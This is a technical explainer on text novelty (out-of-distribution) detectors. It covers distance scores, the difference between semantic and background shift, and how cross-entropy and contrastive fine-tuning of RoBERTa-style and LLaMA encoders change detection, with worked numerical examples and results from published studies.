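# Training and adjusting text novelty detectors to respond to meaning instead of domain and style

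## What does a text novelty detector measure, and why does surface form dominate it?

A text novelty detector scores each incoming text by how much it differs from the detector's training texts, and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In-distribution (ID) texts come from the same source and the same classes as the training data. OOD texts differ from that data in meaning, in surface form (domain, style, length, format) or in both. Developers pair the detector with a classifier, summarizer or translation system so that the system can abstain, or pass the text to a person, when its own answer would probably be worthless.

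Suppose a newspaper trains a classifier to sort its articles into politics, business and sport, and then gives it a science article. The classifier has no label for science, so any label it gives will be wrong and it should abstain. A film review from a personal blog does not fit any label either, and its chatty first-person sentences are unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's confidence is also unreliable. Many novelty detectors flag the review but miss the science article, because the article has the newspaper's usual style and length despite its new topic.

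### From a text to a flag

The first component is an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Much of the research uses BERT or RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in masked words in large text collections. These models produce one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer needs a rule for reducing these to one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average over the tokens, while Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, use the vector for a marker placed at the start of the text.

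A developer can use the encoder as it comes, and its embeddings are then called pre-trained features. The developer can also fine-tune the encoder first, by training it further on the ID texts and their labels until it predicts the labels well. Its embeddings are then called fine-tuned features.

The developer next runs the ID training texts through the encoder and stores either all their embeddings or the mean and a measure of spread. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 BBC articles for this. The novelty score of a new text is a distance between its embedding and these stored reference values. (Many papers flip the sign so that familiar texts score high; here a higher score always means a more novel text.) Finally, the developer sets a threshold, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of ID texts from a fresh validation set (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026, *AP-OOD*). This fixes in advance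 how many familiar texts the detector will wrongly reject, but doesn't control how many novel texts it will wrongly accept.

Two distances recur throughout the literature. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a mean, with each direction scaled by how much the training data spread along it:

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Here z is the new embedding, μ is the mean of the ID embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures their spread. Suppose the ID embeddings have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two uncorrelated directions. A text 5 units from the mean along the wide direction adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same 5 units along the narrow direction add 25. Ren and colleagues use one mean for the whole training set; other detectors measure the distance to each class's own mean.

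The nearest-neighbour score needs no mean and no covariance matrix. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all embeddings to length 1, sort the training embeddings by their distance from the new one, and take the distance to the k-th:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Their experiments used images, with k set to 50 or 200 on the smaller datasets. They dropped the mean and covariance because Mahalanobis detectors assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, and a statistical test rejected that assumption. Uppaal and colleagues applied the same score to text.

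Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. Suppose 20 ID texts have scores of 1 to 20, and four OOD texts have scores of 8.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 30. A threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 ID texts and two of the four OOD texts, so FPR95 is 50%. The OOD text scores higher in 8 + 15 + 19 + 20 = 62 of the 80 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.775. If the lowest OOD score rises from 8.5 to 18.5, AUROC rises to 0.90, but FPR95 stays at 50% because that text is still below the threshold. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still accept half of the OOD texts.

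The metric names are not quite standard. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) reverses the roles of ID and OOD texts in its FAR95, which is the share of ID texts the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD texts.

### Semantic shift and background shift

Most later work builds on a distinction from the same paper. Arora and colleagues split a text's features into semantic features, which correlate with its class, and background features, which are independent of it. If the task is to sort positive film reviews from negative ones, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. A semantic shift changes the semantic features, as in their example of a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the background features but keeps the same classes, as when a sentiment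 classifier for film reviews receives book reviews. The science article above is close to a pure semantic shift.

Real OOD texts often show both kinds of shift, as the blog review does, and Arora and colleagues label each test set by the more prominent one. They acknowledge that dividing features into two independent sets is a simplification.

Nearly everyone wants a detector to flag a new class, but whether it should flag a known class in a new style depends on what the system does next. Arora and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on short film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses, where its accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 93.8% on its own test set. Flagging the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers, and they suggest that adapting a model to new domains may suit such cases better than detection does. But the accuracy of a classifier that judges whether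 one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on a dataset that covers other genres, so a warning would have been useful there. Ren and colleagues trained a summarizer on BBC articles, and it sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Because users may well want summaries of other publishers' news, the researchers combined the novelty score with an estimate of output quality instead of rejecting every unfamiliar source.

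### Why surface form dominates

Surface form dominates partly because a distance adds up deviations in all directions, including those unrelated to the class. Ren and colleagues note that the squared Mahalanobis distance is, up to constants, the negative log-probability of the embedding under a Gaussian, so a Mahalanobis detector in effect estimates how probable the whole text is. Under the assumptions of Arora and colleagues, that probability is the product of a semantic part and a background part, so a change in either one changes it, whereas the background part cancels out of a classifier's probability for a class.

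They tested this in a simulation with 200 features, 40 semantic and 160 background. Both methods used the exact probabilities, so estimation error played no role, yet classifier confidence still generally beat text probability at detecting semantic shift. Text probability combines all 200 features, so ordinary variation in the 160 background features adds noise to it. A more accurate density estimate would not remove this noise.

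The same pattern appeared in real text. On news from classes absent from training, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) had an AUROC of 0.602, compared with 0.789 for classifier confidence. With film reviews as in-distribution data and Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987 and confidence 0.575.

Surface form also dominates because encoders tend to place texts from the same domain close together. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020) embedded 2,000 sentences from each of five domains (film subtitles, medical documents, EU law, the Koran and software manuals) and clustered them into five groups without using labels. With BERT-base, about 88% of sentences landed in a cluster where their own domain was the majority, compared with 54% for averaged word2vec vectors, an older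 kind of embedding that ignores context.

As the paper points out, "domain" here covers topic, genre, style and formality, which all differ between EU law and the Koran. The errors reflect both topic and form. Subtitles that mention a virus went to the medical cluster because of their topic. But the outside sentences assigned to the subtitles cluster, the least topical of the five, mostly had personal pronouns or question marks, which suggests that conversational form mattered there.

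Clustering by domain harms detection because pre-trained RoBERTa barely separates the classes within a domain. Uppaal and colleagues measured angles between embeddings for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of postings to online discussion groups. The class centres lie about 1.5 degrees apart, while a text lies about 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own class. For a collection of HuffPost news, the figures are 3.1 and 9.2 degrees. The news texts form a single cluster, and texts from other datasets form their own clusters some distance away. When the researchers held out some news classes as OOD, those texts overlapped with the training texts and were detected poorly.

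Mahalanobis scaling can widen this gap. ID texts typically come from one source and cover several topics, so their embeddings probably vary more along topic directions than along source directions. Under the formula, a step in a source direction would then add more to the score than an equal step in a topic direction.

The summarizer results are consistent with this, though source and topic change together in them. Ren and colleagues' single-mean distance on the inputs separated BBC articles from online stories, forum threads and chat dialogues with AUROCs of 0.97 and above, but from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of only 0.651. In their translation experiments, its AUROC for legal text was 0.511, barely above chance. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because of vocabulary, since the legal sentences shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did.

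Hofmann and colleagues have since improved on this by replacing the plain average over tokens with a learned weighting. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, their method reached 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance in their own runs. None of their four summarization test sets comes from the BBC, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a new topic from that source.

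### Does style matter when the topic stays fixed?

None of these comparisons isolates style. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, using two French literary works. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* retells one anecdote about a bus journey in different styles. Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* covers crime, politics and many other topics in a single ironic style. The researchers took 73 texts from each and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite them in the style of the other work. Queneau's stories in Fénéon's style gave a class with one topic and one style, and Fénéon's items in Queneau's styles gave a class in which both vary. The four classes, each in French and English, total 584 texts.

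They embedded the texts with 12 models, projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, and measured the average distance of each class's texts from the class centre. If an encoder responds to style, a class with many styles should spread more widely than a class with one. The table shows how many models matched this prediction.

| Prediction | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Many topics spread more than one (styles varied) | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
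| Many topics spread more than one (one style) | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Many styles spread more than one (topics varied) | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Many styles spread more than one (one topic) | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Varying topic spreads texts more than varying style | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Varying the style at a fixed topic clearly changes the spread but does not always increase it. For six models on the English texts, the class with many styles was significantly tighter than the class with one. Icard and colleagues suggest that translation from French may have flattened some stylistic features. Length is another possible explanation, since the English prompt limited GPT-4o's one-style versions to under 30 words and the French prompt set no such limit.

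Topic had the larger effect overall, which counts against any simple claim that encoders respond more to style than to subject. Style outweighed topic in both languages for only one model, XLM-RoBERTa. This multilingual relative of RoBERTa had no further training for sentence similarity, which makes it similar to the encoders in most detection studies. Because the study used 73 literary texts per class and a two-dimensional projection, it is stronger evidence that style affects embeddings than of how large the effect is. It also measured the spread of embeddings, which is not a novelty score.

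Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, isolate the effect of length more cleanly by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, which holds topic and author constant. With averaged embeddings from DeBERTa, another model trained without a similarity objective, the mean cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Very short and very long comments still occupied separate regions after the researchers subtracted the overall mean. They were studying whether online discussion has become more uniform, but their result also implies that if a detector's training texts are all long articles, a short text on a familiar subject can lie far from them because it is short.

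Developers now usually train embedding models with a contrastive objective, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. This seems to make the embeddings less sensitive to style. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 models on a benchmark of style tasks, and every masked-word model, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa, captured style better than every general-purpose semantic embedder. RoBERTa-large scored 47.1 out of 100, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent and much larger semantic model, scored 34.7.

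*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 500 pairs of chatbot responses, the strongest correlations between Qwen3-Embedding-8B similarity and measures of shared content were 0.63 to 0.65. The correlation was only 0.08 with response length and about zero with header use. Evidence from RoBERTa-era encoders therefore probably overstates how much style and format affect a detector built on a current embedder. Neither study computed novelty scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

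Length and source still affect embeddings, too. In Liu and Shu's truncation test, the contrastively trained embedder BGE shifted from 0.452 to 0.612, a larger absolute change than DeBERTa's, while mpnet, another such embedder, barely changed. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) embedded senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills and got clusters dominated by one source, even where both discussed the same policy area. In one of their multilingual search tests, a document's nearest neighbour was its counterpart in the other language only 18% of the time.

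They trace the effect to how developers assemble training batches. Developers often draw a batch from a single source so that the model has to tell the texts apart by content. The training objective then seldom compares texts from different sources, so little prevents each source's texts from clustering in their own region of the embedding space.

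## What does training on class labels gain, and what does it lose?

Most developers fine-tune their encoder on the ID labels anyway, because they need a classifier. This training also rearranges the embeddings that the detector uses to compute distances. With RoBERTa and similar encoders, it makes new classes from a familiar source much easier to detect, but texts from other sources harder to detect.

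### How training rearranges the embeddings

The developer usually puts a small classifier on top of the encoder and trains the two together to reduce the cross-entropy loss. In the simplest version, the classifier has one learned vector w for each class. It multiplies the embedding h by each of these vectors and converts the results into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{w_j^\top h}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top h}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

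Here y is the correct class, so the loss L is small when the classifier gives that class a probability close to 1. In the newspaper classifier, training on a politics article moves its embedding towards the politics vector and away from the business and sport vectors. This happens with every politics article, so they gather in one region of the embedding space, and the business and sport articles gather in two others.

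The derivative of the loss shows which directions training acts on:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_y$$

The right-hand side contains only class vectors. If a property of the text, such as whether it comes from a newspaper or a blog, doesn't help distinguish the classes, the loss has no term that preserves it. The same encoder weights represent many properties, so an update that separates politics from sport can also make newspaper and blog text harder to tell apart. With two classes, such as positive and negative sentiment, the derivative is a multiple of the difference between their vectors, so training pushes embeddings along a single line.

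Uppaal and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on class labels split a single domain cluster into well-separated class clusters. After ten epochs (passes through the training data) of cross-entropy training, the class centres of 20 Newsgroups were 92 degrees apart, up from 1.5, and a typical text was 14 degrees from its own class centre. On NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost news, the class centres were also 92 degrees apart after training, and a typical text was 24 degrees from its own.

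Training on class labels opens up empty space between the classes, which helps a detector recognize a newspaper's science article as novel when science is not one of the known classes. The article contains some evidence for each known class but strong evidence for none, so it will often land in one of the gaps, where there are no training texts. Before training, it would have been in the middle of the single cluster formed by the newspaper's articles.

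The same gaps are a problem for a film review from a blog. The pre-trained encoder placed it far outside the newspaper's cluster. Uppaal and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned encoder moves such a text towards one of the known classes but not all the way, so it ends up between the most similar class clusters. That position is still unusual, but it is closer to the newspaper's texts than before.

A new class may not land in a gap between the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained to separate trucks from cars. The classifier can do this without learning what distinguishes a dog from either, and if the dog shares the features it uses to identify trucks, it will classify the dog as a truck with high confidence. By this argument, a classifier's features are the wrong basis for novelty detection altogether.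 How often the problem arises in text has to be measured.

Fading of the difference between newspapers and blogs makes detection worse only if the blog text's deviation shrinks by a larger factor than the ordinary variation among the training texts, or if other variation masks it. If training shrank all embeddings equally along the direction that separates newspapers from blogs, the Mahalanobis distance wouldn't change, because it divides by the spread of the training data, which would shrink by the same factor.

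### Two before-and-after comparisons

Uppaal and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, on nine pairs of ID and OOD data. Seven pairs use 20 Newsgroups as training data and take their OOD texts from collections built for other tasks. One pair tests background shift, with long film reviews from IMDB as training data and short ones from SST-2 as OOD texts. The last pair holds out some NewsCategory classes as OOD. The researchers kept near-synonyms such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side of the split so that a held-out class would really be new.

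One study trained an encoder for ten epochs with cross-entropy alone and with two variants, one of which adds a contrastive loss. Most of the study's results come from a single run.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the two kinds of shift separately in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They built four benchmarks for each kind and averaged every result over five random seeds. For semantic shift, they held out classes from two news collections (NewsCategory and AGNews) and used the "unknown" requests included in two collections of dialogue-assistant requests (ROSTD and CLINC150). For background shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDB, and tweets with Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset, using each collection once as training data and once as OOD data. The task is the same within each pair: judging sentiment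 in the first and recognising toxic language in the second.

They also used RoBERTa-base, trained it for five epochs and kept the version that did best on in-distribution validation data. Both studies measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean before and after training, so only the encoder changed.

Average FPR95 fell from 70.68% to 33.89% under semantic shift but rose from 29.90% to 80.95% under background shift. The table shows the individual benchmarks and the average length in tokens of their ID and OOD texts.

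| Shift | Training texts | OOD texts | Length, ID / OOD | FPR95 pre-trained | FPR95 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | NewsCategory | Held-out classes | 30 / 29 | 90.14% | 58.16% |
| Semantic | AGNews | Held-out classes | 23 / 21 | 87.64% | 64.06% |
| Semantic | ROSTD | Unknown requests | 7 / 7 | 31.33% | 1.06% |
| Semantic | CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 8 / 9 | 73.30% | 12.26% |
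| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 19 / 230 | 0.01% | 91.28% |
| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 230 / 19 | 1.54% | 47.78% |
| Background | Twitter | Jigsaw | 17 / 68 | 44.40% | 88.49% |
| Background | Jigsaw | Twitter | 68 / 17 | 73.65% | 96.25% |

Results on all eight benchmarks change in the expected direction, but individual results differ widely from the averages. After fine-tuning, a detector trained on ROSTD misses almost no texts from new classes, while one trained on AGNews still accepts nearly two thirds of them. The pre-trained detector's strong results under background shift come mostly from the film reviews. It was already poor at telling tweets from Wikipedia comments.

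The benchmark's four background-shift tasks also have only two classes each, while its semantic-shift tasks have between 4 and 150. A two-class task gives the encoder the narrowest training signal, so some of the damage in the lower half of the table may come from the choice of task, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### New classes from a familiar source

The split of NewsCategory by Uppaal and colleagues gives a similar picture to the one by Chen and colleagues. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC on the held-out classes was 0.550 before training, little better than chance, and 0.877 after ten epochs of cross-entropy. FPR95 fell from 93.9% to 46.7%. (The paper's main results give identical figures for cross-entropy and for the contrastive variant, which looks like a copying error. Its epoch-by-epoch results for cross-entropy give 0.887 and 47.9%, so the conclusion stands either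 way.)

This gain depends heavily on which distance is used. With the nearest-neighbour score, the pre-trained encoder already reached an AUROC of 0.816, and training raised it to about 0.925. So the pre-trained embeddings contained a good deal of information about the new classes, and the Mahalanobis distance to class means was a poor way to use it. Even after training, both scores accepted nearly half of the texts from new classes at the usual threshold.

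The measured gain from fine-tuning also depends on how a text is reduced to one vector. Chen and colleagues used the vector of the marker at the start of the text. Averaging the token vectors from the pre-trained model's first and last layers instead lowered its mean FPR95 under semantic shift from 70.68% to 47.54%, without any training. Fine-tuning lowers FPR95 by about 14 percentage points from that baseline, compared with 37 from the start-marker baseline. Under background shift, averaging raised mean FPR95 by about 6 points.

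Requests to dialogue assistants show the largest gains. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained several encoders to recognise intents, meaning what the user wants done. Averaged over ten runs, a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.984 on CLINC150 and 0.998 on ROSTD, with FPR95 at 7.3% and 1.0%. A convolutional network trained on the same CLINC150 labels, starting from older word vectors, accepted 27.8% of the unknown requests. RoBERTa's pre-training must therefore contribute a lot to its result, alongside the labels.

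Podolskiy and colleagues also looked into why it works. They rewrote the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over the principal components of the training data, the uncorrelated directions along which it varies:

$$d^2 = \min_c \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here y is the text's deviation from the mean of class c along direction i, and λ is the within-class variance of the training data in that direction. After training, the embeddings of CLINC150 requests sit close to 150 class centres that are nearly at right angles to one another, so the training data varies very little outside about 150 directions. In the remaining directions λ is tiny, and even a small deviation produces a large term in such a sum. When the researchers plotted the terms for each request, the unknown requests had unusually large terms in these directions. They saw no such pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or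 in the convolutional network.

The errors were mostly requests close in meaning to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". This is a mild form of the truck-and-dog problem, since the training labels did not require the encoder to separate sending a message from reading one. The third dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents, some of which the researchers held out at random. The average FPR95 was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, because the result depended on whether the split separated two similar intents.

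ROSTD is probably too easy to be a good test of meaning. Podolskiy and colleagues describe its unknown requests as mainly subjective, under-specified or over-emotional, which is partly a difference of style. The pre-trained detector also already rejected more than two thirds of them. The news collections are a better test because the held-out articles come from the same source and have the same length as the training articles. Fine-tuning clearly helps on these collections, but the detector still misses about half or more of the new classes.

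### Texts from other domains

With 20 Newsgroups as training data, the pre-trained detector of Uppaal and colleagues wrongly accepted 1.2% of IMDB reviews and none of the texts from the other six collections. After cross-entropy training, it accepted between 8.7% and 28.5% of the texts in each collection. The highest rate was on RTE, a set of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. AUROC understates the damage, since on RTE it fell only from 1.000 to 0.945.

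Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with texts from other tasks. FPR95 rose from 0.01% to 15.75% with 20 Newsgroups as training data, and from 35.79% to 48.82% with SST-2. These losses are much smaller than those in the background-shift half of their benchmark.

Training harmed the IMDB detector of Uppaal and colleagues more. Ten epochs raised the share of SST-2 reviews it accepted from 0.4% to 61.8% and lowered its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.893. The next table shows FPR95 during cross-entropy training on three of their pairs, with the classifier's accuracy on ID test texts in brackets.

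| Training texts and OOD texts | Pre-trained | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCategory, held-out classes | 93.9% | 62.6% (74.5%) | 52.5% (87.2%) | 47.9% (89.0%) |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0% | 22.1% (79.1%) | 24.3% (84.3%) | 28.5% (85.8%) |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.4% | 25.4% (93.8%) | 47.8% (92.7%) | 61.8% (93.9%) |

On 20 Newsgroups most of the harm came in the first epoch, when the class clusters formed. On IMDB the harm kept growing, although the classifier was as accurate after one epoch as after ten, so training could have stopped early without losing accuracy. On NewsCategory, where the novel texts came from new classes, more training kept improving detection with the Mahalanobis distance, but the nearest-neighbour score was best after the third epoch, with an FPR95 of 44.6%, and had worsened to 48.9% by the tenth.

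Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on BERT-base and on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. After fine-tuning, all three models accepted 33% to 35% of OOD texts under semantic shift and 81% to 85% under background shift. Before fine-tuning, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large accepted about 60% under background shift, twice as many as RoBERTa-base. Fine-tuning therefore raised their acceptance rate by about 24 points, compared with 51 for RoBERTa-base.

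Accepting texts from an unrelated task is clearly an error, but a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews may well handle long ones. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting such texts because accuracy tends to drop significantly under background shift and mistakes can have serious consequences. But Arora and colleagues found no drop when they moved a sentiment classifier from film reviews to Yelp. The rise to 80.95% is best read as a measure of how far the detector has stopped reacting to surface form, and as a measure of harm only in some applications.

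### Is the lost information mostly length?

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning erases information about general linguistic properties that the class labels don't require. They tested this by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property of a text from its embedding alone. If the probe succeeds, the embedding still contains information about that property. They saved versions of RoBERTa at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2 and probed each one for sentence length and for whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, which requires information about word order. Each probe had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences.

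As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on the sentiment task rose, but both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. The researchers report similar trends on their other background-shift datasets.

This is a correlation over the course of training, so anything else that changed steadily during fine-tuning would correlate with the fall in AUROC just as well. The test also doesn't show which of the two properties matters for detection, or whether either does. Training methods designed to preserve pre-trained features recovered part of the drop, which gives some further support to the causal reading.

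Part of what fine-tuning removes may be the ability to detect length. SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230, so a detector could separate the two collections very well just by counting tokens. The average lengths of the tweets and the Wikipedia comments differ by a factor of four. These pairs therefore differ in length as well as background, whereas ID and OOD texts in the semantic-shift benchmarks have almost the same average length.

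The tests on texts from other tasks show the same pattern. Postings in 20 Newsgroups average 289 tokens, while the five extra OOD collections that Chen and colleagues used average between 10 and 48. With 20 Newsgroups as training data, the pre-trained detector accepted almost none of the OOD texts. With SST-2, whose texts are much closer in length to those in the five collections, it accepted more than a third. Newsgroup postings are unusual in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

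But length can't be the whole explanation. Newsgroup postings and IMDB reviews have similar average lengths, and Uppaal and colleagues cut all texts off at 256 tokens, which brings them closer still. Their pre-trained detector nevertheless accepted only 1.2% of the IMDB reviews, and cross-entropy training raised this to 20.6%. On this pair, fine-tuning must have weakened the detector's response to something besides length, perhaps topic, vocabulary or format. Neither study repeated its background-shift tests with texts of equal length, a simple way to measure how much of the effect remains.

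### Does the trade-off hold for large language models?

The closest test on larger models is *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), which used Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. To measure detection of new classes, the researchers held out half of the intents in each of CLINC150's banking and travel domains. To measure detection of texts from other domains, they trained on SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups and tested on datasets from other tasks. They represented each text by the embedding of its last token.

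In the researchers' main fine-tuning method, the model learns to write the name of the correct class as its next words, so it needs no added classifier. They trained only small matrices added to the model and left its original weights fixed. With the 7-billion-parameter model and the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 on the held-out intents fell from 56.8% to 23.1% for banking and from 68.0% to 4.5% for travel. Almost nothing was lost on texts from other tasks, where FPR95 was 0% before training and stayed below 0.5% afterwards.

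When Liu and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a classifier, as the RoBERTa studies do, detection on SST-2 was worse throughout, and the distance-based scores worsened most. So the model's larger size alone does not explain why the trade-off disappeared, and how it was trained on the labels also mattered. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that a new classifier starts from random vectors and pushes the embeddings towards them, while the class names are already in the model's vocabulary.

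Liu and colleagues also leave out the case where Chen and colleagues found the greatest damage. When they trained on SST-2, they dropped IMDB from the OOD texts because both are sentiment datasets, so they have no result for background shift with unchanged classes. LLaMA itself dates from 2023.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison before and after training on class labels with embeddings from a current large language model. The closest is *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), which tested Qwen3 models without training them on any labels. On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean had an AUROC of 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.791 for BERT. With training texts from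 SST and OOD texts from other collections, the larger Qwen3 model reached 0.951, slightly below BERT's 0.965.

Larger pre-trained models thus seem to provide some of the sensitivity to new intents that smaller encoders get from labels. Barkley and colleagues conclude that frozen models match or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. For language, though, the fine-tuned models in their comparison are versions of BERT adapted without the task's class labels, and the best of them reached 0.821 on CLINC150. The RoBERTa model that Podolskiy and colleagues trained on the intent labels in 2021 reached 0.984 on the same dataset, well above the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Labels probably still help with new intents, but nobody has measured how much they would help Qwen3 or how much they would reduce its performance on other domains.

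Recent overviews cite different findings from the older experiments. *Trust The Typical* (2026) cites Uppaal and colleagues for the view that fine-tuning breaks up the domain clusters that detection relies on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites the LLaMA study for the view that fine-tuning on ID data can improve detection. Both statements are accurate for the shifts and training methods in those experiments.

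## Do contrastive losses add anything to ordinary training on labels?

Cross-entropy training clusters texts by class only as a side effect of learning to classify them. A contrastive loss directly adjusts the distances between texts, pulling those of the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart. The hope is that tighter, better-separated classes will leave more empty space between them, making a new class easier to detect.

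In tests with RoBERTa and similar encoders, contrastive losses barely improved detection of new topics from a familiar source, but one of them made detectors much better at flagging texts from some other sources. Contrastive training also modestly improved detection of novel requests to dialogue assistants, mostly when training data was scarce.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, compared two contrastive losses. They kept the cross-entropy loss, because the classifier still has to work, and added a contrastive loss with a weight λ, which they set to 2:

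$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda L_{\text{cont}}$$

One option for the second term is the supervised contrastive loss, which other researchers had already used to improve classification accuracy. For one anchor, the text with which the loss compares the rest of the batch, it is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{p} \log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{s_a/\tau}}$$

Each text in the batch serves as the anchor once, and the batch loss is the average of the losses for all anchors. The cosine similarity s between a text's embedding and the anchor's is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. The first sum is over the m positives p, which are the other texts in the batch with the anchor's label. The sum in the denominator is over every text a in the batch except the anchor, including the negatives, which have different labels. The temperature τ controls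 how strongly the loss concentrates on the texts most similar to the anchor.

Suppose the anchor is a politics article and the temperature is 0.3. The batch also contains one other politics article (the positive), at cosine 0.9 to the anchor, and two sport articles (the negatives), each at cosine 0.6. The positive contributes e^(0.9/0.3) = 20.1 and each negative e^(0.6/0.3) = 7.4, so the fraction is 20.1/34.9 = 0.58 and the loss is about 0.55. If training moves the sport articles to cosine 0, each contributes 1, so the fraction rises to 20.1/22.1 = 0.91 and the loss falls to about 0.09. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss would already be about 0.09 with the sport articles at 0.6, because at a lower temperature only negatives very close to the anchor add much to the loss.

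The derivatives show how hard the loss pushes and pulls at each point. Write q for a text's share of the sum in the denominator. With a single positive,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_n} = \frac{q_n}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_p} = -\frac{1-q_p}{\tau}$$

where n is one of the negatives and p the positive. In the example, the push on each sport article falls from 0.71 to 0.15 as the sport articles move away, and the pull on the other politics article falls from 1.41 to 0.30. Both shrink by the same factor. Once the classes are well apart, the loss therefore does little to tighten them further, although with several positives some pull remains until all are equally similar to the anchor.

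### The margin-based contrastive loss

Zhou and colleagues proposed a second loss, which has separate terms for pulling and pushing. For one anchor with m positives and k negatives, it is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{d}\left(\text{pull} + \text{push}\right)$$

$$\text{pull} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{p} D_p$$

$$\text{push} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{n} \max(0,\ \xi - D_n)$$

Here D is the squared distance between a text's embedding and the anchor's, without any rescaling to length 1, and d is the number of dimensions. The loss for the batch is again the average over all anchors. Because of the maximum in the push term, a pair of texts from different classes adds to the loss only while its squared distance is below the margin ξ. A fixed margin would be hard to tune without OOD texts, so the loss resets it for every batch to the largest squared distance between the embeddings h of two texts i and j with the same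 label y:

$$\xi = \max_{y_i = y_j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose the same-class pairs in a batch have squared distances of 1 and 4, so the margin is 4. A politics article and a sport article at squared distance 3 add 4 − 3 = 1 to the sum for that anchor, and a pair at squared distance 5 adds nothing. If training then halves all distances within classes, the margin falls to 1, and the pair at squared distance 3 also stops contributing, although the distance between its articles hasn't changed.

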